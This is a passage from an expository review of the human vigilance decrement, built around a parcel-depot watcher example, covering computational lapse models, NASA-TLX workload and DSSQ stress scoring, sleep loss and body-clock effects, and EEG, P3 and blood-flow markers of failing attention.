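The kind of extra demand may matter more than the amount. Luna and Barttfeld's paper cites an analysis of four experiments in which Stearman and Durso found no decline when people had a second task but worse performance when the instructions were complex. This suggests that giving the depot's watcher a different size limit for each type of parcel could do more harm than adding a simple second duty.

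### Computational models

A theory stated only in words can fit almost any result. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) makes this criticism of depletion theory, calling it "qualitative and vague" at best. A computational model must specify how each event leads to a response, so researchers can estimate which part of the process changes.

In the experiment reported in *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task*, people saw a mark on each trial and judged whether its position came from a narrow or a wide spread around the center of the display. The model assumes that an attentive person compares the mark with two cutoffs, one on each side of the center. An inattentive person guesses. If λ is the share of trials on which the person is inattentive and g is the chance of guessing "signal", then

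P(report) = (1 − λ) × P(report when attentive) + λ × g

The researchers let sensitivity, the criterion, the lapse rate λ and the guessing rate g vary during the session. In the fitted model, the fall in hits came from more caution, lapses and a change in guessing. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, the 356-person study, reached a similar conclusion.

The equation also shows how separate changes add up. The watcher in the running example has a hit rate of 77 percent and a false-alarm rate of 4 percent while attentive. If the watcher lapses on 5 percent of events and guesses "signal" in 30 percent of those lapses, the overall rates are 75 percent and 5.3 percent. If lapses then rise to 15 percent of events and "signal" guesses fall to 10 percent of lapses, the hit rate drops to 67 percent, while the false-alarm rate hardly changes, at 4.9 percent. If the criterion also rises from 0.5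 to 0.9, the hit rate drops to 56 percent and the false-alarm rate to 2.8 percent. In total, the hit rate falls by 19 percentage points with no change in the watcher's sensitivity.

Theories that assume constant capacity predict this pattern, in which watchers judge as well as ever when attentive but are attentive less often. But the model measures only lapses, so its estimate would be the same whether the watcher had lost control, chosen to daydream or briefly fallen asleep.

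*Hybrid framework of fatigue* proposes that microlapses are brief rests from effortful attention, which competes with a comfortable, low-effort state. The pull of the comfortable state grows over time. When performance drops below the person's goal, they either try harder and recover temporarily or accept a lower standard. The framework does not specify what in the brain triggers the switch. Curley and colleagues proposed that the trigger is a brain signal that follows errors. They expected the memory version of their line task to involve more effort and produce a larger signal, but the signal was smaller.

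Microlapses may also explain why some jobs slow down more than others. In the model Gartenberg and colleagues used, one microlapse makes another more likely while the person is handling the same event. Jobs that require several steps per event should therefore slow most at the later steps. The slowing in their eye-tracking experiment fits this prediction.

### Comparing the accounts

The table lists each theory's predictions. Some entries are inferences, because several of the theories do not specify the effects of rest or reward.

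| Account | What falls during the watch | Rest | Added demand | Reward | What a supervisor should try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | Capacity for mental work | Restores it | Steeper decline | Little help once capacity is low | Clearer signals, fewer duties, breaks |
| Mindlessness and boredom | Engagement with the task | Helps by breaking the monotony | Helps if it adds variety | Helps if it adds interest | Variety and reminders of the goal |
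| Resource control | Control over attention | Helps if control recovers | Helps if engaging, harms if it strains control | Helps if it strengthens control | Reminders and breaks |
| Opportunity cost | Value of watching compared with alternatives | Helps if people can do what they want | Harms unless it makes the job more worthwhile | Quick recovery | Make hits matter, remove distractions |
| Adaptive gain | Apparent value of the task, then the brain's response to signals | Helps if it restores a moderate baseline | Best at a middle level | Quick recovery | Stimulate drowsy watchers, calm restless ones |
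| Energy budget | Available brain fuel, or willingness to use reserves | Refills it | Steeper decline | A short boost from reserves | Breaks, with incentives for short critical periods |
| Expectancy | Expected share of signals, and so readiness to report | Little effect | Little effect if signals stay as common | Helps if it makes misses costlier | Realistic practice, a stated cost for misses |

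The expectancy explanation has the best support, because watchers grow more cautious in most studies that measure caution well. But it does not explain lapses or why experienced watchers decline. The reward results favor opportunity cost and adaptive gain over strict depletion, although depletion still has some support because a second task caused lapses in well-rested people. Resource control fits the rise in daydreaming, but its central prediction has only weak support. Neither the energy-budget account nor the brain mechanism in adaptive gain theory has been tested directly as a cause of the decrement.

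Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that the decrement comes from several interacting causes. This is plausible partly because they can act at different speeds. A new watcher may learn within minutes that signals are rare, become bored over the next half-hour and grow sleepy toward the end of a night shift. One change can also make another more likely, since someone who no longer expects a signal has less reason to resist daydreaming.

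The depot can use its own records to decide what to try first. If hits and false alarms both fall but the watcher still catches obvious planted parcels, caution is the more likely problem, and explaining how serious a miss is should help. If the watcher starts missing the planted parcels too, lapses are more likely, and the depot should try breaks and fewer distractions.

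## Measuring workload and stress

The depot's records can show how many bad parcels a watcher catches, but not how much strain the job puts on the watcher. Watchers usually rate vigils as hard work, even though the job looks restful to an onlooker because the watcher sits beside a belt and lets nearly everything pass. Resource theorists use those ratings as evidence that a vigil drains mental capacity. A supervisor can use them more modestly, to learn what people find hard about a vigil and whether a change has made it easier.

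### The NASA Task Load Index

The usual measure of workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (TLX). In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland (1988) describe starting with ten factors that might affect workload, which people had rated in 16 experiments. The final version has six scales.

People first rate the task on each scale by marking a line with 20 equal steps, which gives a number from 0 to 100. Then, from each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, they choose the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they choose it, from 0 to 5. The table shows one watcher's answers after a watch at the depot.

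| Scale | What the watcher rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, looking and remembering the task took | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure there was | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | How successful the watcher was, from good (0) to poor (100) | 40 | 1 | 40 |
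| Effort | How hard the watcher had to work to do that well | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | How discouraged, irritated and stressed the watcher felt | 75 | 3 | 225 |
| Total | | | 15 | 1,055 |

The overall score is 1,055 divided by 15, or about 70. The performance scale runs from good to poor, and NASA's manual warns that this order confuses some people.

Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings. This watcher's average is 56, 14 points below the weighted score, mostly because the low rating for physical demand counts as much as the others. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) warns that the two scores can differ greatly. Most watchers sit still, so a vigil will often look easier in unweighted scores than in weighted ones. *Design Matters* (2025) adds that researchers draw the scales and round the ratings in different ways, which may bias results. A supervisor should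 therefore use one version throughout.

The TLX also has no scale for boredom or fatigue. Its developers dropped an earlier fatigue scale because they found fatigue irrelevant to workload, and they found that stress and frustration overlapped.

### What watchers' scores look like

A TLX score means little without something to compare it with. Grier, in *How High is High?*, pooled overall scores from earlier studies to provide a benchmark. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* provides another, from 19 studies of a test in which people do several cockpit-like tasks at once. The average TLX score was 25 for easy versions of the test and 63 for hard ones.

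Vigils tend to score closer to the hard versions. In *Cyber Vigilance* (2016), Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues had 24 people monitor internet traffic for 40 minutes. New addresses and port numbers kept appearing at the top of the screen, and the signal was a new entry that matched one already in its column. The average unweighted score was 54, or 61 if physical demand is left out. In *Effects of sensory modality and task duration on performance, workload, and stress* (2004), scores for another 40-minute vigil were also in the middle of the range, while Grier's factory inspectors gave scores near the upper end.

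Mental demand and frustration usually contribute most to the score. In the internet watch, participants instead gave the highest ratings to mental demand, time pressure and effort, perhaps because they had to scan a crowded display and answer within three seconds.

Faster events raise the score. Sawyer and colleagues found an average of 60 when the display changed 16 times a minute and 48 when it changed 8 times. According to *Viewing the Workload of Vigilance Through the Lenses of the NASA-TLX*, ratings are also higher when people must compare events with memory, and when the signal is something missing rather than something present. Fainter signals should also raise the score because they make each judgment harder, but the effect of salience on detection is better established. *The Effects of Signal Salience and Caffeine on Performance, Workload, and Stress* (2000) reproduced that effect,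 along with high workload ratings, in a vigil of only 12 minutes.

### Stress before and after a vigil

Researchers usually measure stress with the Dundee Stress State Questionnaire (DSSQ), which people fill in before and after a task. Its ten scales combine into three broad factors:

- Engagement covers energy, motivation and concentration.
- Distress covers tension, unpleasant mood and a lack of confidence and control.
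- Worry covers self-focused thoughts, low self-esteem, and intruding thoughts about the task or other matters.

The full version has 96 questions. Industry researchers often prefer a 24-question version, which *Inhibiting the Physiological Stress Effects of a Sustained Attention Task* used.

Matthews, Warm and Washburn (2005), in *Diagnostic Methods for Predicting Performance Impairment During a Sustained Attention Task*, compared the effects of a vigil with those of short, busy tasks. In the study, 187 students judged line lengths, did a memory task and did a tracking task, spending two minutes on each. For the vigil, they later spent 40 minutes watching a display like those used in air traffic control. Both the short tasks and the vigil raised distress, but only the vigil reduced engagement, and the reduction was large.

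People may keep thinking about a task even as they disengage from it. Grier and colleagues found that, at the end of the vigil, their factory inspectors scored about half a standard deviation higher than a large British comparison sample on thoughts about the task and their own performance, although their overall worry was no higher than normal.

These questionnaires can also help identify who is struggling. In *Signal salience and the mindlessness theory of vigilance*, people's ratings of their energy after the watch were related to both their overall performance and how fast it had declined. Their reports of unrelated thoughts were related only to overall performance. However, because people rated their energy after the task, knowing they had done badly may have made them feel more tired.

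Hormones and heart rate have been less informative. Matthews and colleagues measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in saliva taken at the start, after the short tasks and after the vigil. They noted that earlier studies disagreed about how cortisol relates to performance. Their summary of results lists engagement, ways of coping and blood flow in the brain as predictors of later vigilance, but not cortisol. Davies and Parasuraman concluded in 1982 that neither heart rate nor sweating, measured by how well the skin conducts electricity, reliably tracked vigilance. A supervisor therefore has little reason to prefer these measures to a questionnaire.

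### Active and passive fatigue

In 2001 Desmond and Hancock distinguished two kinds of fatigue. Active fatigue comes from constantly adjusting one's actions, as when driving in heavy traffic. Passive fatigue comes from monitoring something that seldom requires any action, such as a car that drives itself. Active fatigue should mainly show up as distress, and passive fatigue as a loss of engagement.

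The results from Matthews and colleagues roughly fit this distinction. However, the short tasks took only six minutes in total and always came before the vigil, so some of the loss of engagement may have come from spending longer in the laboratory. Distress also rose during the vigil, so watching does not produce purely passive fatigue.

Studies of other tasks suggest that falling engagement is a more distinctive sign than rising distress. In *The Effects of Stress on Tourniquet Application and CPR Performance*, people giving emergency first aid became more distressed but also more engaged. In *Validity and Reliability of the Heart Rate Matching Task*, people judging their own heart rate became more distressed, but their engagement didn't clearly change. A watcher's rising distress could therefore come from almost any difficulty, while a sharp fall in engagement suggests that the job doesn't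 hold the watcher's attention.

Monitoring can cause boredom, the unpleasant state of wanting to be absorbed in something and not managing it, even when detection doesn't decline. Studies that Grier and colleagues cite found that people became more restless, tired and sleepy during a vigil and had more headaches. Depot managers who track only missed parcels would not notice this until people began to quit or call in sick.

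### Whether high ratings mean high demand

A high TLX score can come from boredom as well as from hard judgments. Because the TLX has no boredom scale, bored watchers can report boredom only as frustration, or as the effort of staying in the chair and looking at the belt. Suppose a second watcher at the depot finds bulges easy to judge but hates the job. This watcher rates mental demand at 40 (weight 3), physical demand at 10 (0), temporal demand at 20 (1), performance at 70 (2), effort at 80 (4) and frustration at 90 (5). The weighted ratings total 1,050, so the score is again 70. A slower belt might help the first watcher but make the second even more bored.

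The conditions in laboratory vigils could by themselves produce high ratings of workload and stress. Grier's inspectors handed over their watches and phones, then sat alone in a small soundproof room for 50 minutes. They knew only that the vigil would last no more than 90 minutes. The comparison group sorted cards for four minutes, so the large difference in ratings reflects both the watching and the much longer confinement.

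Confinement and boredom are unlikely to fully explain the high ratings. The 12-minute vigil also produced high ratings, although people had much less time to grow tired of sitting there. In the internet watch, frustration averaged about 51 with the faster display and 36 with the slower one. If boredom were the main source of frustration, the slower display should have been at least as frustrating. But only 12 people used each speed, so these averages are rough.

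The overall score probably reflects both the judgments and the tedium. Comparing scores from two versions of the same watch is more informative than looking at a single score, because the chair, the room and the length of the watch stay the same. The depot could separate the two causes by having one group watch for slight bulges, another watch for obvious ones, and a third sit facing the belt with nothing to detect, all for the same length of time. If the third group reported as much effort and frustration as the first, the judgments would not be the main source of the strain.

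### When workload and performance part company

Wang and Pinto (2023) point out in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* that different measures of workload often disagree, and that low workload can also impair performance. A supervisor therefore can't infer how well people are monitoring from how hard they say the task is, or the reverse.

In the internet watch, people caught 83 percent of signals when 20 percent of events were signals but only 72 percent when 5 percent were, yet their workload ratings did not clearly differ. This makes sense if rare signals mainly make people more cautious, because being more cautious does not have to take more work. In the 2004 experiment, people detected signals more accurately by ear than by eye but rated the workload about the same. Their stress eased toward the end of the watch only when they listened.

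People may also maintain their performance by trying harder, as the absentminded people in Grubb's study seem to have done. In the internet watch, the hit rate stayed near 80 percent for half an hour and then fell to 69 percent in the last ten minutes. Sawyer and colleagues suggest that the pay and the importance of the work motivated people to keep up their performance until they no longer could. That is plausible, but people rated their workload only once, at the end, so we can't tell from the ratings whether effort rose before performance fell.

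The TLX may also fail to show the workload added by a second duty. *Viewing the Workload of Vigilance* found that the TLX reflected the difference between single and multiple tasks less well than the Multiple Resource Questionnaire, on which people rate how much a task uses each of several mental processes. If the depot gives its watchers another job, an unchanged TLX score is weak evidence that the extra job is harmless.

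### Taking ratings at the depot

Watchers should fill in the TLX as soon as a watch ends. Stopping them partway through would give them a rest, which could restore performance. The timing of the ratings matters because frustration rose steadily in the 2004 experiment. To see how workload builds up, the depot can end some watches after 15 minutes, others after 30 and others after an hour. NASA's manual recommends that people practice using the scales first. They need to choose between the scales in each pair only once for each type of task, after they have tried it.

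The stress questionnaire also requires a rating before the watch, since someone may arrive already tired or upset. Answering one questionnaire may affect answers to the other, so Grier's group gave each inspector only one. A depot with few watchers could use the two questionnaires on alternate days and add a direct question about boredom to both.

The most useful comparison is another seated job, such as checking address labels at one's own pace, done by the same people for the same length of time and at the same time of day. A second comparison, using the same belt but with obvious bulges, would show how much of the workload comes from the signal being hard to see.

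One watcher's score is too noisy to justify a change to the job. The TLX's test-retest reliability, the correlation between scores from two occasions, is 0.83. If scores typically differ between people by about 15 points, one person's score could move by up to 17 points between two watches by chance. The depot should look for a pattern that recurs across several watchers and watches. No fixed score marks when a job becomes too demanding, but the patterns below are a starting point.

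| Ratings compared with the other seated job | Detection | Likely problem | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| High mental demand or time pressure, more distress | Falling | Judgments are too hard or too fast | Clearer signals or a slower belt |
| High frustration and boredom, modest mental demand, less engagement | Falling or steady | Tedium | Shorter watches or a change of job between them |
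| High effort and distress | Steady | People are keeping up by trying harder | Lighten the job before misses increase |
| Low workload | Poor | Caution, loss of interest or misses that nobody notices | Check false alarms and planted parcels |

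## Allowing for sleep loss, fatigue and time of day

Suppose the depot runs its parcel watch around the clock, and watchers miss more bulging parcels at 04:00 than at 10:00. There are three possible causes, and a roster can mix them. The watcher may have been at the belt too long without a break, may have been awake too long or slept badly all week, or may be working at an hour when the body is set for sleep. People call all three "fatigue", but they need different remedies. A short break can undo the effect of time on task, but only sleep makes up for lost sleep. Neither a break nor extra sleep resets the body clock, which can take several days to adjust even after a flight to a new time zone.

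### Sleep pressure and the body clock

Sleep researchers usually explain alertness with two processes. Sleep pressure builds up while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The circadian rhythm, a cycle of about 24 hours controlled by a clock in the brain, promotes wakefulness. Van Dongen and Dinges (2005), in *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*, write that this effect is strongest in the early evening and weakest in the early morning.

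During the day the two processes oppose each other. Sleep pressure rises from the morning onward, but the drive to stay awake rises too, so a rested person stays about equally alert until evening. At night that drive fades while sleep pressure keeps rising in anyone who stays up. Someone who felt fine at 22:00 can therefore be very sleepy a few hours later.

Both processes were evident when 13 young men stayed awake for 88 hours and took the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT) every two hours. They lapsed more with each day of lost sleep, but always less by day than by night, so they improved each morning without having slept. After two nights with seven hours in bed, they were almost back to normal.

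Time awake and time of day usually increase together, so their effects are hard to tell apart. In *Dynamics of neurobehavioral performance variability under forced desynchrony* (2011), Zhou, Ferguson and colleagues separated them by having 13 young men live on a 28-hour day in a laboratory without clocks or daylight. The men's bedtimes moved four hours later each cycle, so they took tests at many combinations of time awake and body-clock time. Their reaction times became more erratic the longer they had been awake and the closer they were to the body clock's low point, even within 18 hours of waking. A watcher who sleeps all afternoon before a night shift will have less sleep pressure but still have to work through that low point.

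### What lost sleep does to attention

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) pooled 70 articles on healthy adults who had gone without sleep for up to 48 hours. The largest losses were in simple attention, measured by tests like the PVT that require no discrimination. Lapses worsened by 0.76 standard deviations, which would put the average sleep-deprived person below about three-quarters of rested people. Reasoning accuracy fell by only 0.13 standard deviations, a difference that could be due to chance. A supervisor therefore can't judge whether someone is fit to watch a belt at 04:00 by whether they still talk sensibly.

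The parcel watch isn't simple attention by this definition, because the watcher must distinguish bulging parcels from normal ones. Tests of more complex attention showed smaller losses, 0.48 in accuracy and 0.31 in speed, but few of them were vigils. Two that were, with nine and eight people, showed losses of 2.2 in speed and 1.0 in accuracy. Those samples are tiny, but they suggest that the average for complex attention understates the loss on a long watch.

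Many watchers sleep too little for weeks, though few miss a whole night's sleep. In 2003 Van Dongen, Dinges and colleagues published an experiment in which healthy adults spent four, six or eight hours in bed each night for 14 nights. Lapses stayed rare in the eight-hour group but increased across the two weeks in the four- and six-hour groups. HealthDay's *When You Don't Snooze, You Lose* reports zero or one lapse per ten-minute test in people who slept enough and up to 16 in those who didn't.

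HealthDay also equates both short-sleeping groups with people who had gone three days without sleep, which exaggerates the six-hour result. According to a review of the experiment by the scheduling company Soon, *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, the six-hour group ended up lapsing about as often as people who had missed one night's sleep, and the four-hour group about as often as people who had missed two.

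The researchers found that lapses rose almost in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. A person who spends six hours in bed each night is awake for 18 hours a day, 2.2 hours over the limit, and accumulates about 30 excess hours in 14 days. A person who stays up through one night until the next bedtime is awake for about 40 hours and accumulates about 24 excess hours. These totals are close enough to explain why the groups performed alike.

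People did not feel the full effect of the short nights. Three days without sleep raised their ratings on a standard sleepiness scale by more than two points, but two weeks of short nights raised them by only about one. The groups sleeping four and six hours a night reported similar increases in sleepiness, although the four-hour group performed worse. Ratings are still somewhat useful, since people in other experiments did report feeling much less alert at the worst hours. A supervisor should believe a watcher who reports being sleepy, but should not rely on a watcher's report of feeling fine after ten short nights.

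Researchers disagree about whether performance keeps getting worse as sleep restriction continues. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), people spent a week with three, five, seven or nine hours in bed. Response speed kept falling in the three-hour group but seemed to level off in the five-hour and seven-hour groups. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* followed people for two weeks. With five hours in bed, lapses increased more than twice as fast in the second week as in the first, but with six and a half hours they increased at about the same rate in both weeks. One week may therefore be too short to show that people have adapted.

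Practice can hide the effect of short sleep. In the 2003 experiment, people with eight hours in bed got steadily better at an arithmetic task, while those with four hours hardly improved. Without the comparison group, the short sleepers would have seemed unharmed because their scores never fell. A new watcher at the depot who sleeps too little could likewise keep a steady hit rate when practice should have raised it.

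### Microsleeps and unstable attention

Sleepy people respond less consistently as well as more slowly. In *Sustained attention performance during sleep deprivation* (2001), Doran, Van Dongen and Dinges described state instability, a condition that shifts within seconds and is neither full wakefulness nor sleep. The person's effort to stay awake competes with mechanisms that start sleep, so a normal response can come just before a complete failure to respond. Besides these lapses, even the fastest responses slowed in the study's men who stayed awake for 88 hours.

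Microsleeps, or brief involuntary sleeps, lasted up to 15 seconds in Buckley's experiment. Parcels at the depot arrive every six seconds and stay in view for four, so a 15-second microsleep hides one or two of them completely. Only 1 parcel in 100 is bad, so a watcher could have about 50 such microsleeps before one caused a miss, and the depot's detection records would hardly show the problem.

In 2025 Zinong Yang, Laura Lewis and colleagues at MIT reported what happens in the body during these failures. According to Trafton's *Sleep deprivation research*, they tested 26 volunteers once after a normal night and once after a night without sleep. The volunteers lay in a brain scanner and pressed a button when a cross became a square or when they heard a beep. The researchers recorded brain waves, blood oxygen, heart rate, breathing, pupil size and the flow of cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid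 that cushions the brain.

When attention failed, fluid flowed out of the brain, and it flowed back in when attention recovered. The pupils began to narrow about 12 seconds before the outflow and widened again after the lapse. Heart rate and breathing also slowed. Waves of fluid normally wash through the brain during sleep and help clear waste, so the researchers suggested that a sleep-deprived brain tries to catch up on this cleaning at the expense of attention.

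The study shows that these events happen together, but not that the fluid causes the lapse. The pupils change first, so something earlier could cause both. The researchers suggest the system that releases norepinephrine, a chemical that adaptive gain theory also links to changes in attention. Whatever the cause, such a lapse seems to be part of a change in the whole body, so a watcher is unlikely to prevent it just by deciding to concentrate.

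### Whether sleep loss steepens the decline

Severe sleep loss worsens performance overall and makes it decline faster during a task. Tucker, Basner and colleagues (2009), in *The Variable Response-Stimulus Interval Effect and Sleep Deprivation*, gave ten-minute PVTs to 68 people during 54 hours without sleep and to 16 people who slept normally. The sleep-deprived people slowed more as the test went on. Sleep loss did not affect their ability to prepare for a stimulus over a few seconds, so it seems to impair sustaining attention over minutes in particular.

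Van Dongen and Dinges likewise note that a 20-minute PVT produces much more than twice as many lapses as a 10-minute one. Sleeping less at night can have a similar effect. In *Observing changes in human functioning during induced sleep deficiency and recovery periods*, people did a Stroop task, which requires ignoring conflicting information. Their accuracy fell by about 2 percent within a session while their sleep was restricted and by nearly as much during recovery, but it did not fall when they were rested.

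Zhou's group found no such steepening within 18 hours of waking, even though performance became more erratic. The decline may therefore steepen only when sleep pressure is high. A watcher who has been awake for 20 hours falls between the conditions of these studies. That person will probably start the watch at a lower level and may also decline faster. All the PVT results come from tests of 10 or 20 minutes, so they cannot show what happens over an hour at the belt.

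### When extra demand makes it worse

According to one theory, sleep loss impairs performance most on dull tasks, so giving a sleepy person a harder task might reduce the impairment. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* found larger losses in sustained attention than in working memory, as this theory predicts. But making the memory task harder did not change the effect of sleep loss.

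Chua, Fang and Gooley (2017), in *Effects of total sleep deprivation on divided attention performance*, found that a heavy enough task load worsens performance during sleep loss. Thirty men stayed awake for 40 hours and repeatedly listened for even numbers, first as their only task, then while also watching for a color, and then while also following a moving square. Adding tasks increased errors in the listening task only after the men's usual bedtime. Nearly four in five of those errors were missed signals.

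Adding only the second task hurt the men's performance little more when they were sleepy than when they were rested, as in most earlier studies. Most of the extra decline when they were sleepy came with the third task. However, that task always came in the last five minutes of a 15-minute test, so some of the decline could reflect time on task. At the depot, a simple second duty might keep a night watcher awake, as the joystick task did in Buckley's experiment, but adding two duties would be unwise.

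### Why some watchers cope better

People differ greatly in how much sleep loss affects them. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, kept people awake for 36 hours at a time, in sessions weeks apart. Before two of these sessions, participants spent a week with 12 hours in bed each night, so earlier sleep loss could not explain the differences. Some people's performance barely declined while others' declined a lot, and each person's decline was similar both times. Stable differences between people explained 67.5 percent of the variation in PVT performance.

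Before a third session, the same people had only six hours in bed each night for a week. This affected their results much less than differences between individuals did. *Changes in performance and bio-mathematical model performance predictions during 45 days* found similar variation among crew members in a simulated space mission. They generally did worse after five hours of sleep than after eight, but the best-performing third showed no clear loss.

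A supervisor cannot easily tell in advance who will resist the effects of sleep loss. Scores during the first 12 hours awake explained less than a quarter of the differences in scores during the next 24. People who coped well on the PVT, a reaction test, did not necessarily cope well on memory tests, so their resistance may not carry over to spotting bulges.

People also differ in chronotype, their tendency to sleep early or late. An evening type's clock usually reaches its low point later, so a 04:00 watch may be easier for that person than for a morning type, and a 07:00 watch harder. Chronotype is weak grounds for assigning nights, because a supervisor can't judge from it how well someone tolerates lost sleep. Chua and colleagues excluded people with extreme chronotypes and anyone who had done shift work, so their averages may not fit the people who work nights.

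### Comparing 10:00 with 04:00

A fatigue model estimates alertness from a person's sleep and working hours. A simple one can compare a watcher who got up at 07:00 and starts at 10:00 with one who got up at 08:00 and starts at 04:00 the next morning. If both slept eight hours, their sleep pressure after t hours awake is roughly

P = 1 − 0.91e^(−t/18)

on a scale from 0 to 1. The body clock's push to stay awake at hour h is

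C = −cos(2π(h − 6)/24)

which puts the low point at 06:00, as Lim and Dinges did. Net sleepiness is P − wC, where w is the weight that the model gives to the clock. The table adds reaction times and alertness ratings from *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness, Circadian Phase*, for people in its control group at the best and worst combinations of time awake and body-clock time.

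| | 10:00 watch | 04:00 watch |
|---|---|---|
| Hours awake at the start | 3 | 20 |
| Sleep pressure, P | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| Clock's push to stay awake, C | −0.50 | −0.87 |
| Net sleepiness | 0.23 + 0.50w | 0.70 + 0.87w |
| Nearest published average reaction time | 306 ms | 571 ms |
| Nearest published alertness rating (higher is better) | 74 | 42 |

The model ranks the 04:00 watcher as sleepier whatever the weight, because both processes make that watcher sleepier. The published figures support this ranking, but they probably exaggerate the gap between these two watches, since 10:00 is not the body clock's best hour. Results also varied widely around the average of 571 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 584. In people who were short of sleep for weeks, the average at the worst combination was 2,614 milliseconds, although longer periods awake may have contributed.

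Other comparisons depend on the weight, w. Suppose one watcher starts at 04:00 after 6 hours awake and another at 20:00 after 20 hours awake, both having slept well beforehand. Their net sleepiness is 0.35 + 0.87w and 0.70 − 0.87w respectively. The 04:00 watcher is sleepier only if w is more than about 0.2, so two reasonable models with different weights could rank these shifts in opposite orders.

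Models based only on sleep pressure also underestimate the effect of several short nights in a row. They predict that people will stabilize within a few days, because sleep pressure falls faster during sleep when it starts higher, but lapses in the 2003 experiment kept increasing for two weeks. Counting hours awake beyond 15.8 a day fits those results better but doesn't account for time of day. By that count, one day with 20 hours awake is about as harmful as two days with six hours in bed, even if the 20-hour day ends with a watch at 04:00.

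An average limit also fits individuals badly. Soon reports that the 15.8-hour limit varied between people with a standard deviation of about 3.6 hours, so the same roster could be easy for one watcher and exhausting for another. Errors in the sleep record make the fit worse. A roster shows only when someone was off duty, and even in a quiet laboratory, people with eight hours in bed slept for only about seven.

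A predicted reaction time does not show how many parcels a watcher will miss. A watcher who takes 600 milliseconds to respond has had a lapse by the PVT's definition, but can still stop a parcel that stays in view for four seconds. The depot can test a model's ranking by comparing the first ten minutes of many 04:00 and 10:00 watches, using the same kinds of planted parcels. Time on task is then equal, so a consistent difference would reflect sleep, the body clock or differences between the people on each shift. Having the same people work both shifts would remove the differences between people.

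## Detecting failing attention from the brain, eyes and body

A roster can show that the depot's 04:00 watcher is likely to be sleepy, but not the minute when the watcher stops noticing what is in the parcels. Detection records show the lapse only afterward, and slowly, because only six bad parcels pass in an hour. Researchers have looked for physical signs of failing attention that a sensor could record continuously. Many such signs change, on average, over a vigil, but there is much less evidence for what a warning device needs, which is a sign that changes before a particular miss.

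### Brain waves and the P3

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records small voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Theta waves cycle about 4 to 8 times a second, and alpha waves about 8 to 12 times. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a review in which a rise in both was the most common EEG change as people tired on a task. Researchers disagree about the rise in alpha, which may mean that the brain is processing less of what the eyes see or that the person is making more effort to keep watching.

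Some of the best evidence linking alpha to individual misses comes from an experiment by O'Connell and colleagues, described in *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving*. People watched for events that lasted longer than the rest. Alpha was higher before the events they missed than before those they detected, and the difference began up to 20 seconds beforehand, or about three parcels earlier at the depot. But the difference is between averages of many trials, so alpha could still be a poor guide to any single parcel.

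The link also varies with the task and the person's state. In *Extended wakefulness alters the relationship between EEG oscillations and performance*, bursts of alpha indicated higher vigilance in rested people. In a breath-counting task, alpha fell just before people noticed their minds had wandered. A device that treated all high alpha as inattention might therefore sound an alarm when a rested watcher was most alert.

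The P3, or P300, is the brain response that was weaker when people made errors on the SART. In *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement*, people spent 40 minutes watching for pairs of jets on a collision course. A new pair appeared every two seconds, and 3.3 percent were signals. In the second half, the P3 after a signal was smaller and peaked later, at 625 milliseconds instead of 594. People whose P3 shrank more also tended to lose more sensitivity (d′). The correlation was 0.41, so the change in the P3 accounted for about 17 percent of the variation in how much sensitivity people lost.

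A single P3 is hard to pick out from the brain's other activity, so researchers average many of them. This experiment had about 26 signals in each half, too few to divide the brain recordings into shorter periods. The depot's watcher would need more than four hours to see 26 bad parcels. The P3 also comes after the signal, too late to prevent a miss.

### Blood flow and oxygen

Transcranial Doppler ultrasound measures how fast blood moves through the arteries that supply the brain. *Neuroergonomics* reports that blood flow slows over a vigil as detection falls, whether people are watching or listening for signals. The slowing occurs only when they are doing the task, so sitting still for a long time cannot be the whole cause.

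These findings don't show that blood flow can identify a particular miss, because any measure that changes steadily during a watch, even elapsed time, will track the average decline in performance.

The pattern may also differ with age. Harwood, Greenwood and Shaw (2017), in *Transcranial Doppler Sonography Reveals Reductions in Hemispheric Asymmetry in Healthy Older Adults*, recorded blood flow in the brain during a one-hour vigil in people aged 18 to 24 and 66 to 77. Blood flow differed less between the two sides of the brain in the older group. A device calibrated on young adults might therefore misjudge attention in older people.

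Near-infrared spectroscopy shines light through the skull to estimate the blood's oxygen level in the outer part of the brain. Hamann, van Klaren and colleagues (2026) consider it for pilots in *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit*, partly because electrical noise disturbs it less than EEG. But the reading depends on both how much blood arrives and how much oxygen the brain uses, so a change can have several causes. It also lags behind brain activity by several seconds, and a parcel at the depot is in view for only four seconds. Researchers have used oxygenation, like blood flow, to support the depletion account, but a trend over a whole vigil is weak evidence about single misses.

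### The attention network and the locus coeruleus

No single part of the brain is responsible for vigilance. In 2013 Robert Langner and Simon Eickhoff pooled brain-imaging studies of sustained attention and found activity in many regions, mostly on the right side. Hemmerich and colleagues list these areas from the analysis:

- toward the front of the brain, the anterior insula, presupplementary motor area, midcingulate cortex, midlateral prefrontal cortex, ventral premotor cortex and inferior frontal gyrus
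- farther back, the intraparietal sulcus, inferior parietal lobule and temporoparietal junction
- deeper or lower down, the thalamus and the vermis, the middle strip of the cerebellum

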